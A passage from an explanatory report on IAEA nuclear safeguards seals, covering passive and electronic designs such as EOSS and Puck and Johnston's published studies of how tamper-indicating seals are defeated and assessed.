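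A loop seal needs plugs because the wire enters through them. White and colleagues think that the plug material dries out, hardens and becomes porous, and they planned to look for another. Until they find one, the Puck is unsuitable for a container that inspectors visit every three months, because the seal could turn dark between visits without being opened. The engineers designed the seal to fail visibly, which is safer than failing unnoticed. However, an intruder could open a seal that had already turned black without being detected, and inspectors who often saw false alarms might stop taking the colour seriously.

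The idea may suit containers with nothing passing through the wall. For loop seals, the main lesson of the Puck project is that a good tamper indicator is not necessarily a usable seal. The chemistry responded to holes and to removal of the wire, but a small rubber plug caused problems.

### Adding a chip to the seal

Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also developed a larger version called Puck/SAW. It contains an antenna and a surface acoustic wave chip, which turns a radio signal from a reader into a ripple on the surface of a crystal and sends back an altered signal. The chip needs no battery because the reader's signal supplies the energy.

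An inspector can use the chip to identify the seal from a distance and to check that the wire is unbroken. *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (Smartt, 2025) explains that the laboratories had dry spent fuel stores in mind. These stores hold so many sealed containers that checking each one up close takes a lot of work and exposes inspectors to radiation.

The readers for COBRA and the FVPS have to come close to the seal, and reading from a distance avoids this. But the radio reply identifies only the chip and tests only the wire, so someone may still have to look at the seal's body for the colour change. The summary of the final report lists both versions as designed, developed and tested, and does not mention a new plug material.

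The Ceramic Seal, an earlier project with a fluorescent coating, also added a battery. It is a loop seal about the size of a thimble. Its body is almost pure alumina, a ceramic that tends to shatter into fragments that are hard to reassemble. A winding path through the base holds the wire, so no tool is needed to secure it.

Conductive layers inside the Ceramic Seal carry electrical signals, and a break in a layer interrupts them. The seal's circuit also monitors whether the cap is still connected to the base. It starts up only when the inspector closes the seal, and it accepts cryptographic keys only once, so nobody can load new keys later. To read the seal's log, the inspector connects a handheld reader to contacts on the cap. The prototype that Smartt and colleagues described in 2014 could not test its own wire, so inspectors still needed an external instrument to check it. Smartt and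 colleagues expected a seal to last 12 years under stressed conditions.

*Ceramic Seal* (Smartt, Romero and colleagues, 2016) still presented the design as research into future technologies. The FVPS, which the IAEA adopted, has neither a ceramic body nor electronics. The Ceramic Seal's battery makes it an active seal, so it is not in the table below. Both versions of the Puck in the table are prototypes.

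| Seal | Identity feature | Integrity feature | Reader | Reusable | Suitable environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup seal | Hidden scratches and solder smears | Case shows damage; wire needs a separate check | Image comparison in Vienna after removal | No | Harsh conditions, for years |
| COBRA V | Fibre-end pattern and reflective particles | Fibre-end pattern changes if someone cuts or reopens the loop | Verifier head with camera | No | Places where an inspector can reach the seal, including dry casks |
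| Ultrasonic bolts (JCSS, USSB) | Random metal discs | Pin breaks on attempted removal | Ultrasonic transducer with automated comparison | No | Under water and in high radiation, for decades |
| UOSB | Random metal discs | Breakable pin and fibre loop | Ultrasonic transducer, plus a COBRA or electronic seal for the fibre | Bolt: no | Dry spent fuel casks |
| FVPS | Etched structures and patterns | Tamper-indicating features in the body | Handheld reader with lens and light | No | General use on containers, hatches and casks |
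| Puck | Coloured bead pieces and bubbles | Contents turn black in air | Naked eye for the colour change | No | None yet for long-term use; darkens within months |
| Puck/SAW | As Puck, plus the chip's identifier | As Puck, plus a check of the wire | Radio reader at a distance | No | Intended for dry spent fuel stores |

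## How does an electronic seal watch and report?

A passive seal can't be reused once it is opened, so it suits a cask that stays shut for decades better than a storeroom that staff enter every week. An active seal, also called an electronic seal, suits the storeroom because it can log many openings. According to Sandia's training slides, the IAEA was using about 2,000 active seals around 2006, compared with 30,000 passive seals a year.

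### From VACOSS to EOSS

The IAEA's first electronic seal was the Variable Coding Seal System (VACOSS), which the Jülich Nuclear Research Center in West Germany designed in the late 1970s. *The Application of Electronic Sealing Systems for Nuclear Material Monitoring* (Stein and Kennepohl, 1978) presented it as a small, reusable seal for rooms, containers and measuring instruments. In the production model, a battery-powered microprocessor monitored a loop of optical fibre (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988, *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model*). An inspector could plug in a reading unit, called an adapter box, and read the records while the seal stayed on the container (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1989, *The Environmental Qualification of the VACOSS-S Seal*). The IAEA began using the seal routinely in the early 1990s.

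VACOSS sent a pulse of light through its loop every 250 milliseconds. The manufacturer cast the electronics in resin to prevent tampering, and a switch detected any opening of the housing. The batteries lasted 18 months, according to Richter, who worked on both VACOSS and its successor. Replacing them required opening the housing, which the seal logged as tampering. With about 1,500 seals in use, the IAEA would have needed roughly 1,000 battery changes a year.

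The memory was also small, holding only ten time-stamped events according to Sandia's slides. If an opening and a closing each take one entry, a door that staff use once a day fills the memory in five days. In 1998 the IAEA asked for 1,000 entries in its next electronic seal, enough for 500 days at the same rate. It also wanted the seal to log inspectors' actions and the condition of its own equipment, and to protect all its data with longer cryptographic keys.

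According to the IAEA handbook, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) replaced VACOSS because the manufacturer no longer supported VACOSS and EOSS was more secure. Germany developed EOSS for the IAEA with the participation of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Sandia assessed its vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, according to Haddal, Blair and Finch's *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*. New equipment also had to pass tests of temperature, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic interference (Richter, Rosenstock et al., 2004). The IAEA approved EOSS in 2005 and began to introduce it the following year. The handbook still listed VACOSS among its seals in 2011.

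### Light pulses in a thin fibre

EOSS is a box with a laser and a light sensor inside. An optical fibre leaves the box, passes through the closure and returns to the sensor. The user connects and disconnects the fibre without tools. About every 125 milliseconds, the laser sends a short pulse into one end of the fibre. The pulse reaches the sensor only if the loop is closed, so if it doesn't arrive, the seal records an opening with the date and time.

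An intruder might try to fool the sensor by shining a light into it while the fibre is disconnected. EOSS therefore also checks for light when its laser is off, and treats any it finds as a sign of tampering. This check would detect a steady lamp, so the intruder would have to match the timing of the laser's pulses.

He could also try to cut the fibre and rejoin it between two pulses, but he would have only an eighth of a second, and the type of fibre makes the job harder. EOSS uses single-mode fibre, whose core is so narrow that light can travel along it in only one way. The handbook gives the diameter of the cable as 9 micrometres, which must mean the core, since the glass and jacket around it make the cable much thicker. To restore the light path, the intruder has to line up two of these cores very precisely. In 2011 the IAEA knew of no method of splicing the fibre in the time available.

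That statement covers only cutting and splicing between pulses. Someone might instead try to route the light around a section of fibre before cutting it, so that every pulse still reaches the sensor. Richter says only that optical fibre is generally harder to bypass than electrical wire, and that the precision of single-mode systems adds to the difficulty.

In 2011 the fibre could be more than 1,000 m long, ten times the maximum length the IAEA had specified in 1998. A single loop of this length could pass through many doors in a building, which would reduce the number of seals needed, but a break would not show which door someone had opened.

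The seal checks its loop with a pulse every 125 milliseconds, or about 252 million times a year. A passive seal that an inspector visits every three months is checked four times a year. The gain in security is smaller than this difference in frequency, because a broken passive seal stays broken and one examination covers the whole period since the last. The extra checks mainly establish when the seal was opened, which a passive seal cannot show. The EOSS log records that time to within a fraction of a second, if its clock is right.

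### A secret key in place of a random mark

The IAEA identifies its passive seals by a physical pattern that nobody knows how to reproduce. It identifies an EOSS seal by cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers stored in the seal's memory. The seal uses these keys to protect its messages, and a device without them cannot produce messages that pass the IAEA's check. The seal also uses the keys to confirm that a command comes from an authorised user, so an intruder cannot simply instruct it to clear its log.

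Anyone who reads the keys out of an EOSS can load them into a second device, and the IAEA could not tell that device's messages from those of the original. The seal's case therefore has to destroy the keys before an intruder can reach them. A COBRA seal is harder to copy, because even a forger with a perfect photograph of its metal particles cannot make another seal to match.

The case has two compartments. The outer one holds the main batteries and the connectors, so IAEA staff can replace a battery without disturbing the electronics, which they could not do with VACOSS. The inner one holds everything an intruder would want to reach. Microswitches detect if this compartment is opened. A foil containing fine wires lines the inside of the housing, so a drill coming through the wall breaks a wire.

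When the seal recognises such an attack, its processor erases the keys. If an intruder tries to prevent this by removing the main batteries first, a separate emergency battery inside the seal powers the erasure. In 2011, the handbook gave the emergency battery's lifetime as about ten years.

Richter describes a subtler attack. At very low temperatures, some memory chips keep their contents for a long time without power, so an intruder could in theory freeze the seal, short-circuit the battery and read the keys. EOSS therefore measures its own temperature and erases the keys if it gets too cold.

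After the erasure, the seal can no longer prove its identity, and the IAEA cannot use it again. Records that headquarters received and checked earlier remain good evidence, but the IAEA cannot rely on the seal for the period after those records. A technical fault that triggers the erasure has the same effect, even if nobody has touched the material.

### Authentication, encryption and state of health

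Data authentication lets the recipient check that a record came from the right seal and that nobody has changed it since. Encryption hides the record's contents from anyone without the key. State-of-health data describe the equipment's condition, including how much battery power it has used and the highest and lowest temperatures it has reached.

The IAEA needs authentication above all, because its records pass through cables and computers on the inspected party's premises. Encryption mainly protects the country and the operator, who may not want outsiders to learn when staff open a store of plutonium. A message can have either protection without the other. An eavesdropper can read a message that is only authenticated, but cannot alter it undetected.

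Even if a seal's messages are authenticated, an intruder could record its report that the loop is closed and replay it the next day, when the loop is open. Sandia's slides mention methods to counter the replay, insertion, deletion or delay of messages. As one defence, the IAEA's 1998 requirements included a time stamp and a unique serial number for every event, so that a deleted message leaves a gap in the numbers and a replayed one repeats a number.

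EOSS authenticates its data with Triple DES, a cipher in which the sender and recipient share the same secret keys, so a recipient who can check a record could also forge one. This is awkward if the IAEA shares a seal with another inspectorate and neither wants to depend on the other's honesty. Sandia prefers digital signatures, in which the seal signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Signatures require more computing, which is a disadvantage in a device that has to run on batteries for years.

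EOSS keeps state-of-health data in one part of its log and records the openings and closings of the fibre loop in another. A third part records what users did, including when they logged on and when they generated new keys. It also lists possible attacks, such as network requests that the seal refused. An inspector can therefore find out that someone has tried to communicate with the seal, even if the loop never opened.

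### From a broken light path to Vienna

Suppose an EOSS seals a storeroom door, and a technician disconnects the fibre at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. Within about an eighth of a second, a pulse fails to reach the sensor, and the seal's processor logs the date and time. When the technician reconnects the fibre twelve minutes later, the processor logs that time too, so an inspector can calculate how long the seal was open.

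The seal stores its log in non-volatile memory, so neither a power loss nor a failed network connection erases the record. If the seal has no outside connection, an inspector reads the log at her next visit. She learns that the seal was opened no sooner than she would with a passive seal, but she also learns exactly when it happened.

At a site with remote monitoring, a cable up to 1,000 m long connects the seal to a computer. According to the 2011 handbook, up to 32 seals can share one connection. The computer requests the log, and the seal checks that the request is authorised before sending its encrypted and authenticated data. The IAEA handbook lists telephone lines, broadband and satellite among the links to Vienna. The data travel through a virtual private network, an encrypted channel across the public internet. According to Sandia's slides, some sites had cost $10,000 a month to connect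 by older methods.

Only the seal in this chain needs expensive protection. The cables, computers and modems can be ordinary commercial products, because the seal authenticates the data before sending them. Richter points out that commercial contractors can then repair this equipment without the IAEA having to send its own staff. The operator could still stop the reports by cutting the cable, but this would not erase the seal's record, and the IAEA could see the interruption from Vienna.

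The IAEA set up its Remote Monitoring Data Centre in 2007 to receive data from the field. Every night the centre collects and analyses state-of-health data, so technicians can often notice a failing device before it stops working and sometimes correct the fault remotely. Inspectors at headquarters review the data on the material itself and compare each opening with the activities the operator has declared. The twelve-minute opening would need an explanation unless the operator had announced maintenance in the storeroom for Tuesday morning.

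The record exists within a second, but the IAEA may not learn of it until much later, because someone has to transmit it and someone has to look at it. Richter also mentions an option to delay the transmission of surveillance images, with the system releasing each file only after an agreed interval. If an inspectorate accepted such a delay for seal data, it would have to add the delay to its detection time.

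Connecting a facility to Vienna also creates a risk for the operator. The IAEA may want access from Vienna into the facility to update software or fix faults, and an intruder might exploit the same route. Richter calls this risk "non-negligible" and expects operators to grant access only if the IAEA can satisfy their security concerns.

### How a seal triggers a camera

The seal's record of the twelve-minute opening does not show who went in or what they carried out. A camera can show this, but an ordinary surveillance camera might miss it. IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on the site. At one picture every ten minutes, a camera takes 144 a day, or almost 13,000 in three months, and someone could still enter and leave between two of them.

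If the seal is connected to the camera system, opening the loop can trigger a picture immediately. The cameras that the IAEA began introducing in 2012 accept triggers from electronic seals and can take a picture every second. At that rate, a camera would take 720 pictures during the twelve minutes and could then return to its usual interval. The IAEA had linked VACOSS seals to an earlier camera system, which recorded their opening and closing on videotape.

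Triggers also reduce the number of pictures inspectors have to review. Richter reports that recording only when triggered, for example by a change in the scene, can reduce the volume by a factor of up to 20. When a crew seals a cask of spent fuel, the system can save just the sequence in which they attach the seal. This is useful where the operator's staff attach seals without an inspector present, because the pictures show which cask they sealed.

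Linking the camera to the seal makes the camera partly dependent on the seal. If the seal fails, or someone bypasses its loop, no trigger reaches the camera. The inspectorate can reduce this weakness by also having the camera take pictures at regular intervals, so the two devices still provide separate evidence.

### Seals that report by radio

EOSS needs a cable to report remotely, and laying cables to hundreds of casks is expensive. Two other active seals use radio instead. The T-1 radio seal has a loop of plastic fibre 1 mm thick, and its electronics support loop lengths up to at least 30 m. The seal communicates with a receiving unit up to 250 feet (76 m) away, and one unit can serve many seals. In 2004 the T-1 became the first seal that the IAEA could monitor from Vienna, according to Richter. The IAEA accepted it for one site, a nuclear material store at Savannah River in the United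 States.

The T-1 authenticates its messages but does not encrypt them, so anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could learn when someone opened a container but could not forge a report that it was closed. The seal also has a motion sensor, which can detect someone carrying off a container with its loop intact. The IAEA's descriptions of EOSS do not include such a sensor.

Sandia designed its Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA), like the Puck/SAW, for large stores of dry spent fuel. Each seal closes a loop of plastic fibre and sends encrypted, authenticated messages to a central unit called a translator, which stores them and forwards them to a host computer on site or elsewhere. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) lists the seal's components, including a radio, a clock, a temperature sensor and a processor for public-key authentication. Its requirements for active seals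 in general include a fibre loop of up to 50 m, but this is not a measured result for the RMSA.

The RMSA's main advantage over EOSS is its battery life. Haddal and colleagues put it at up to five years, Sandia's slides at four to five, and Hymel at more than five. All three figures come from people who worked at the laboratory that designed the seal. For the main batteries of EOSS, the IAEA handbook listed two years in 2011, while Sandia's slides list three. The two figures may differ because battery life depends on how often someone reads the seal. The IAEA's 1998 requirement of more than two years assumed one reading a day.

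| | EOSS | T-1 | RMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre | Single-mode, 9-micrometre core | Plastic, 1 mm | Plastic |
| Loop length | Over 1,000 m (2011) | At least 30 m | Up to 50 m required of active seals |
| Power | Two lithium AA cells, two years (2011), or external supply | Battery | Battery, about five years |
| Link | Cable of up to 1,000 m, shared by up to 32 seals (2011) | Two-way radio, up to 76 m | Low-power radio to a translator |
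| Data protection | Authentication and encryption | Authentication only | Authentication and encryption |

Plastic fibre is easier to install, and Haddal and colleagues note that workers can fit its ends quickly. But a 1 mm plastic fibre is over a hundred times wider than the core of the EOSS fibre. If single-mode fibre is hard to splice because the work requires precision, as Richter argues, the plastic loops should be easier to splice. The choice depends on how long an intruder could work undisturbed and how many containers the inspectorate has to seal.

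A facility may restrict radio transmitters, and someone can block a radio signal without touching any equipment. Blocking delays the seal's reports but doesn't falsify its log. By 2013 Sandia had been testing Bluetooth and Wi-Fi connections at sites around the world, but it reported that the IAEA did not yet fully accept wireless networking.

### Which electronic seals does the IAEA use now?

The IAEA's 2016 article *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* uses EOSS as its example of an electronic seal. It describes the encrypted log, the remote readings and the links to cameras, but gives no new figures for cable length or battery life. The numbers above therefore describe EOSS in 2011, and later versions may differ.

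It is unclear which active seals the IAEA uses in 2026, or whether it has chosen a successor to EOSS. The FVPS is a passive seal, so it does not replace EOSS. The agency's January 2026 request for help with new containment technologies could also cover active seals.

EOSS is probably still in use, because the IAEA takes a long time to replace an electronic seal. It listed its requirements in 1998, approved EOSS in 2005, and then expected to spend several more years phasing out VACOSS. The RMSA took longer. The IAEA requested it in November 2007, and in 2016 Haddal and colleagues reported that it had passed the agency's certification, was in commercial production and would "soon" be in the field.

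However, EOSS is now old for electronics. Richter wrote that the IAEA generally requires equipment to last up to ten years, and EOSS passed that age in 2015. At about that time, Sandia and Jülich spent a year studying the difficulties of keeping it in service in Germany. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, covers its use while a reactor runs, after it shuts down, and as the owner removes the fuel and dismantles the plant. These stages can take decades, much longer than the design life of most electronics.

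### Holes, flat batteries and obsolete parts

An EOSS log records whether light keeps reaching the sensor through the fibre loop. It will therefore show no opening if someone cuts through the back of the cabinet, removes the hinges or unscrews the fitting that holds the fibre, provided the loop stays closed. Inspectors still have to examine the container and the seal's attachment on site, as they do with a passive seal. Remote monitoring can reduce the number of visits but cannot replace them all.

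A seal also stops monitoring its loop when its main power runs out. The emergency battery in EOSS is there to erase the keys, and an inspector cannot count on it to continue the record. If the main batteries fail a month before her visit, continuity of knowledge is lost for that month, even if the fibre is connected when she arrives. State-of-health reports can warn the IAEA in time, but only if the seal has a link to headquarters. An external supply avoids the problem while it works, but it usually comes from the operator under inspection. Hymel therefore lists independence from the operator's power among the qualities of a good seal.

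Radiation can damage electronics or change the values in their memory. The IAEA wanted its new seal's software to tolerate this, for example by storing several copies of a value and using the value that most of them share. A watchdog function restarts the program if it stops responding. These measures help with temporary errors but do not repair a component that radiation has destroyed.

Even a working seal becomes harder to maintain when the manufacturer stops making parts or supporting the software. An inspectorate can stockpile spare seals and batteries, but the readers and the computers that collect the data also age, and the cryptography may need strengthening. Richter estimated that new safeguards equipment takes at least four to five years to design, test and approve. If an inspectorate waits to develop a replacement until the manufacturer withdraws support, as happened with VACOSS,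 it has to keep the old seals running for years without that support.

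## How well do seals withstand attack?

Inspectors can usually see ordinary failures, such as a dead battery or darkened plastic, but an attacker tries to leave no visible sign. The largest public body of evidence on how easily seals can be defeated undetected comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, a small group led by the physicist Roger Johnston at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. The team defeated every seal it studied closely, including dozens used somewhere for nuclear safeguards. How far these results apply to IAEA seals depends on how the agency checks them and who is attacking them.

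### Five ways to defeat a seal

The team identified at least 105 ways to attack seals. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) sorts most of them into ten categories. Five broader classes are enough for an inspectorate, because each calls for a different defence.

An attacker may cut off the seal and replace it with a copy. Johnston and Warner point out in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that a counterfeiter usually has to imitate only the seal's superficial appearance and perhaps its apparent performance. Random marks and reference images are the main defence. An inspectorate also has to guard its stock of new seals and destroy used ones, which are a source of genuine parts. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) found that many companies were careless about disposal and that most inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the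 suspect one.

The attacker may instead open the original seal and close it again, hiding or repairing any damage. Checking the seal's identity won't reveal this, since the seal is genuine. Designers respond by using materials that are hard to repair, and inspectorates can take seals apart after removal to examine the inside. The IAEA is concerned about both repair and copying, according to a 2024 Sandia press release republished by DSIAC, a US defence information centre.

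An attacker who breaks through another part of the container, such as the back of a cabinet, does not have to repair or copy the seal. Inspectors counter this by examining the whole container or by using a tamper-indicating enclosure, a box that shows penetration anywhere on its surface. Johnston's figures mostly exclude this kind of attack because he usually defines a defeat as opening a seal and resealing it undetected.

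A copied seal can also pass inspection if someone has corrupted the reader, the reference image or the serial number on file. The defence is to keep readers and records out of the host's reach, authenticate the data and check the readers for tampering. Johnston, Timmons and Warner argued in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (2007) that seals and standard encryption did not protect monitoring data well enough against electronic and physical attacks, and they proposed a cipher of their own. Staff can corrupt records too. Johnston, Warner and colleagues criticised the IAEA in *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005) for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including those who process and interpret inspection data.

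Other attackers rely on the seal being checked poorly or not at all. An inspector may be tired, may not know what a doctored seal looks like, or may report a check she never made. Training helps, especially if inspectors can handle seals that specialists have already attacked. Johnston's team also built seals that display a secret code, which an inspector can send to headquarters to prove that she looked.

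One experiment suggests that even experts cannot reliably detect tampering by eye alone. Before a conference on seals in 2006, a student on the team used simple methods to tamper with food and drug packages. About 70 specialists in tamper detection then tried to pick out the packages she had opened, and they did no better than chance. The result does not apply directly to IAEA seals, because consumer packaging has no random marks to compare with a reference image.

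### From 79 seals to 244

In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) defeated all 79 passive seals they studied. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, extended the sample to 94 seals, 91 passive and three electronic. The largest groups were adhesive tapes (28) and metal cable seals (18), and two of the passive seals used optical fibre. Industry and the US government widely used most of the 94 seals.

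The team began each assessment by asking low-level staff, as well as managers and manufacturers, how the seal was used in practice. Members then brainstormed attacks without criticising one another's ideas, picked the most promising, and tried the simple ones first. The team included physicists, an artist and a former car-body repairman. Some attacks required the manual skill of an average artisan, but many did not.

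Johnston and Garcia demonstrated one to three defeats for every seal they tested, 132 defeats in all, using tools that one person could easily carry. A defeat took 4.3 minutes on average, with a range of 3 seconds to 125 minutes. Everything needed for a first attack cost $56 on average and at most $750.

These are the times of a well-practised person working alone. *Tamper-Indicating Seals for Nuclear Disarmament and Hazardous Waste Management* (Johnston, 2001) defines practice as at least eight complete rehearsals, extra work on the hardest steps, and then three attempts in a row, of which at least two would very probably escape notice. Reaching that level could take more than 50 tries for the hardest attacks. By 2001 the sample had grown to 120 seals, and the average time to defeat one was under five minutes overall and under eight minutes for seals used in the nuclear industry. Nuclear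 seals therefore seem to have been somewhat harder to defeat, but the difference would not matter to an attacker with a few hours available.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and Johnston's 2006 article covers 393 attacks on 244 seals. The later sample appears to include the earlier one, so the totals cannot be added together. Half of the 244 seals served critical, high-security purposes. Of the 244, 46 (19%) were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards, a term that also covers countries' measures to protect their own material.

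| Results for 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out an attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 5 or 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The median cost of repeating an attack is 5 cents in Johnston's article and 9 cents in the talk by Johnston and Warner. The means are far higher because a few seals cost much more to defeat again. One person could defeat most of the designs within about two minutes and all of them within about thirty. The defeat in the earlier study took 125 minutes, perhaps longer than this range because the later curve includes only the quickest attack on each seal.

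### Why expensive seals did no better

Across the 393 attacks, each extra dollar in a seal's price was associated with about 0.3 seconds of extra attack time. At that rate, a seal that cost $100 more would delay an attacker by about half a minute. Price accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack time (a linear correlation of 0.10), and the seal's level of technology accounted for less than 4% (a correlation of 0.19).

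Johnston gives two reasons why electronic seals have performed poorly: they have more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to believe the reader even when the seal is visibly damaged. In 2001 he argued that an advanced seal can give better security than a simple one, but only if its users put more work into it, whereas many buy it to save work. The IAEA's newer readers give an immediate result in the field, and an inspector in a hurry may be tempted to rely on that result alone.

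Johnston reports simple, inexpensive countermeasures for about 60% of the attacks and more complicated ones for another 30%. Some require a minor change to the seal, but more often people have to install and check it differently, such as by comparing it with a genuine one. The 2002 study concluded that users almost never made such changes. Since most of the fixes were inexpensive, the attention they required was a bigger obstacle than their price.

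Johnston also proposed a more basic change: "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information and erase it when someone opens them. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to erase or hide that evidence. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has nothing to hide, and he cannot make a convincing copy without knowing the secret. If the secret is two bytes long, he has one chance in 65,536 of guessing it. One prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts.

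EOSS already protects its keys this way, but for its fibre loop it uses the conventional method of logging each opening. Johnston and Warner list the remaining problems with anti-evidence seals, including battery life, control of the secret keys, false alarms and intruders who evade the sensors.

### What counted as undetected

Johnston and Garcia counted an attack as successful if the inspection protocol in use for that seal would miss it. Many of these protocols were weak. According to Johnston, inspectors were often told only to look for signs of tampering, even in critical applications.

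The team later graded its attacks by how thorough a check they would survive. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describe four levels:

- the usual or recommended inspection;
- an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal;
- opening the seal and carefully examining it inside and out;
- examination with the best available forensic techniques.

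The team put about 15% of its 289 attacks, or about 43, at the forensic level because it could not think of any method that would reveal them. Even if each of these was on a different design, the team had no such attack for at least 155 of the 198 designs, or 78%. Those designs may still be vulnerable to one, since the team had little reason to refine an attack that already beat the normal check.

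The grades matter most for the metal cup seal, which staff in Vienna open and compare with a reference image. Johnston wrote in 2001 that a seal is much harder to defeat when the user examines it after removal, and that few programmes did this. The IAEA did, but its routine comparison by eye is closer to a careful look inside the seal than to a forensic examination, so more than 15% of the attacks might go undetected. Johnston's 2001 article includes the metal cup seal in a photograph of typical seals but gives results only for groups of seals, so his figures don't show how often staff in Vienna would miss an attack on this one.

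Checking seals in place reduces this protection somewhat. An inspector with an FVPS reader gets a result immediately but does not take the seal apart. The IAEA could recover some of the protection by bringing back a random sample of seals for closer examination.

The studies also give weaker evidence about detection than about attack times. Sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which, so whether an attack would have escaped notice was often a matter of judgement. Blind tests have a bias of their own, because people who expect tampering tend to see it where there is none. When the team showed volunteers copies of ancient clay seals, the volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many impressions fakes even though they knew that fakes were a small minority. Inspectors who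 rejected genuine seals this often would soon accuse innocent countries of tampering.

Johnston's studies are good evidence that a practised person can open and reseal most kinds of seal in minutes with ordinary tools, but weaker evidence of how often this would fool a trained examiner with a reference image.

### A host state is not a burglar

Increasing the time needed to defeat a seal from 43 seconds to 30 minutes would hinder a thief, who has to leave before the guard comes round. It would make little difference to a country that wants to deceive the IAEA, because the country controls the site, employs the guards and may have months between inspections.

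Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, base their criticism of IAEA equipment on the difference between the two kinds of safeguards. Domestic safeguards protect a country's material from outsiders and disloyal employees, while international safeguards treat the country itself as the suspect. Fences and guards that protect against thieves can then help the country conceal a violation, and an employee who takes part may be obeying the government.

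Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can command roughly a million to a billion times the people and funds of an individual or small group. Money would not be decisive, however, because the median first attack cost $5. A state's main advantage is that it can employ specialists in forgery, electronics and espionage, give them a laboratory, and have them work on a copy until it passes the kind of examination that the IAEA does in Vienna. Johnston's team demonstrated only low-tech attacks, so its figures do not measure what such specialists could achieve.

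The IAEA also cannot rely on secrecy, because a country may insist on understanding and approving any equipment that goes into its nuclear plants, both for safety and to guard against spying. Johnston and Maerli complained that the IAEA had nevertheless taken over the metal cup seal and the T-1 from American domestic use with only minor changes. Staff of the US laboratories maintained that the IAEA had adopted the seals only after modification. Johnston and Maerli also questioned whether seals were good enough to protect the instruments and calibration standards that the IAEA leaves unattended at the facilities it inspects.

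In some places the host's staff attach and remove the seals while the inspector only watches. The staff might leave a seal slightly open or swap it for another. Johnston and colleagues wrote in 2005 that few seals, if any, were designed to guard against a dishonest installer. They recommended measures such as keeping the used parts for later examination.

Defeating seals is in some ways harder for a country than for a thief, who has to fool people only once. A country that diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material may have to defeat several seals, some of them backed by a camera or a second seal of a different type. Any copy it installs must then pass every later inspection, and the country cannot know which seal the IAEA will examine more closely. A 10% risk of discovery might be acceptable to someone stealing cargo, but it is much less attractive to a government trying to hide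 a weapons programme.

### How the IAEA has seals assessed

The IAEA requires a positive result from a vulnerability assessment before it deploys a sealing system (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, 2010). Sandia is one of the laboratories that independently test equipment for this purpose. A negative result can waste years of work, and the seal may never be used.

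This requirement answers one of Johnston's criticisms, that few manufacturers sought an independent assessment. But he also rejects the idea that a seal can pass one, because he thinks every seal has weaknesses and an assessment that finds none is worthless. The requirement is compatible with his view if "positive" means that the assessors found weaknesses and the IAEA judged the remaining ones acceptable. A positive assessment is much less reassuring if it means only that the assessors ran out of time or ideas, because they can never be sure that they have found the best attack.

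There was more agreement about when to assess a seal. Johnston's team often received a seal only when it was ready for production, too late to change the design. In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that assessors join the designers as early as possible. Brockman and colleagues acknowledge that this costs more and delays deployment, but it lets designers correct a basic flaw before they build a product around it. Working with the designers may also make the assessors less independent. Johnston and Garcia warn that people with a stake in a product tend to find few faults in it, so an inspectorate would be wise to have another team assess the finished seal.

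The IAEA used this approach to develop the VOID-3, an improved adhesive seal. *Choosing Seals and Using PSA Seals* (2006), a set of slides on pressure-sensitive adhesive seals, describes them as easy to lift and to copy, and lifting as the likelier attack. It adds that full adhesion takes at least 48 hours. Under the IAEA's limit of about 24 hours, an ordinary label would be removed before its glue reached full strength. Brockman and colleagues' summary doesn't give a figure for how much harder the VOID-3 is to lift than its predecessor, which would be the best measure of the new approach.

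The critics had some ties to the agency. Brockman's co-authors include an R. Johnston, probably the same man, and the Argonne team listed the IAEA among its sponsors.

### What is public about EOSS

Haddal and colleagues do not report what Sandia found when it assessed EOSS in the late 1990s. Sandia was somewhat independent because it had not developed the seal. The seal's designers may have corrected weaknesses that Sandia found, and may also have changed parts that it had examined, before the IAEA approved EOSS in 2005. Sandia also could not have tested the seal against tools that attackers have acquired since the assessment.

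Johnston's results do not show how well EOSS withstands attack. His study of 94 seals came too early to include it, and his later articles do not name the electronic seals in the sample. He found that electronic seals are no harder to defeat than mechanical ones, which is a reason for caution but does not identify a weakness in EOSS.

It makes sense to keep the details of an assessment confidential, because a full report would show attackers how to defeat the seal. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise announced that Johnston's team would not freely share its methods. But Johnston and Garcia argue that assessors can publish a summary without sensitive details. It would state who did the work, whether they had a conflict of interest, how many attacks they tried, and how much time and money each attack took. For EOSS, Haddal and colleagues give only the assessor and the approximate date of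 the assessment.

Outsiders therefore cannot rank the IAEA's seals by how well they resist attack, or tell whether the FVPS is harder to defeat than the metal cup seal. Anyone planning to use one of these seals under a different agreement would need to see the confidential assessment or commission a new one.

### A quantum seal against copied light

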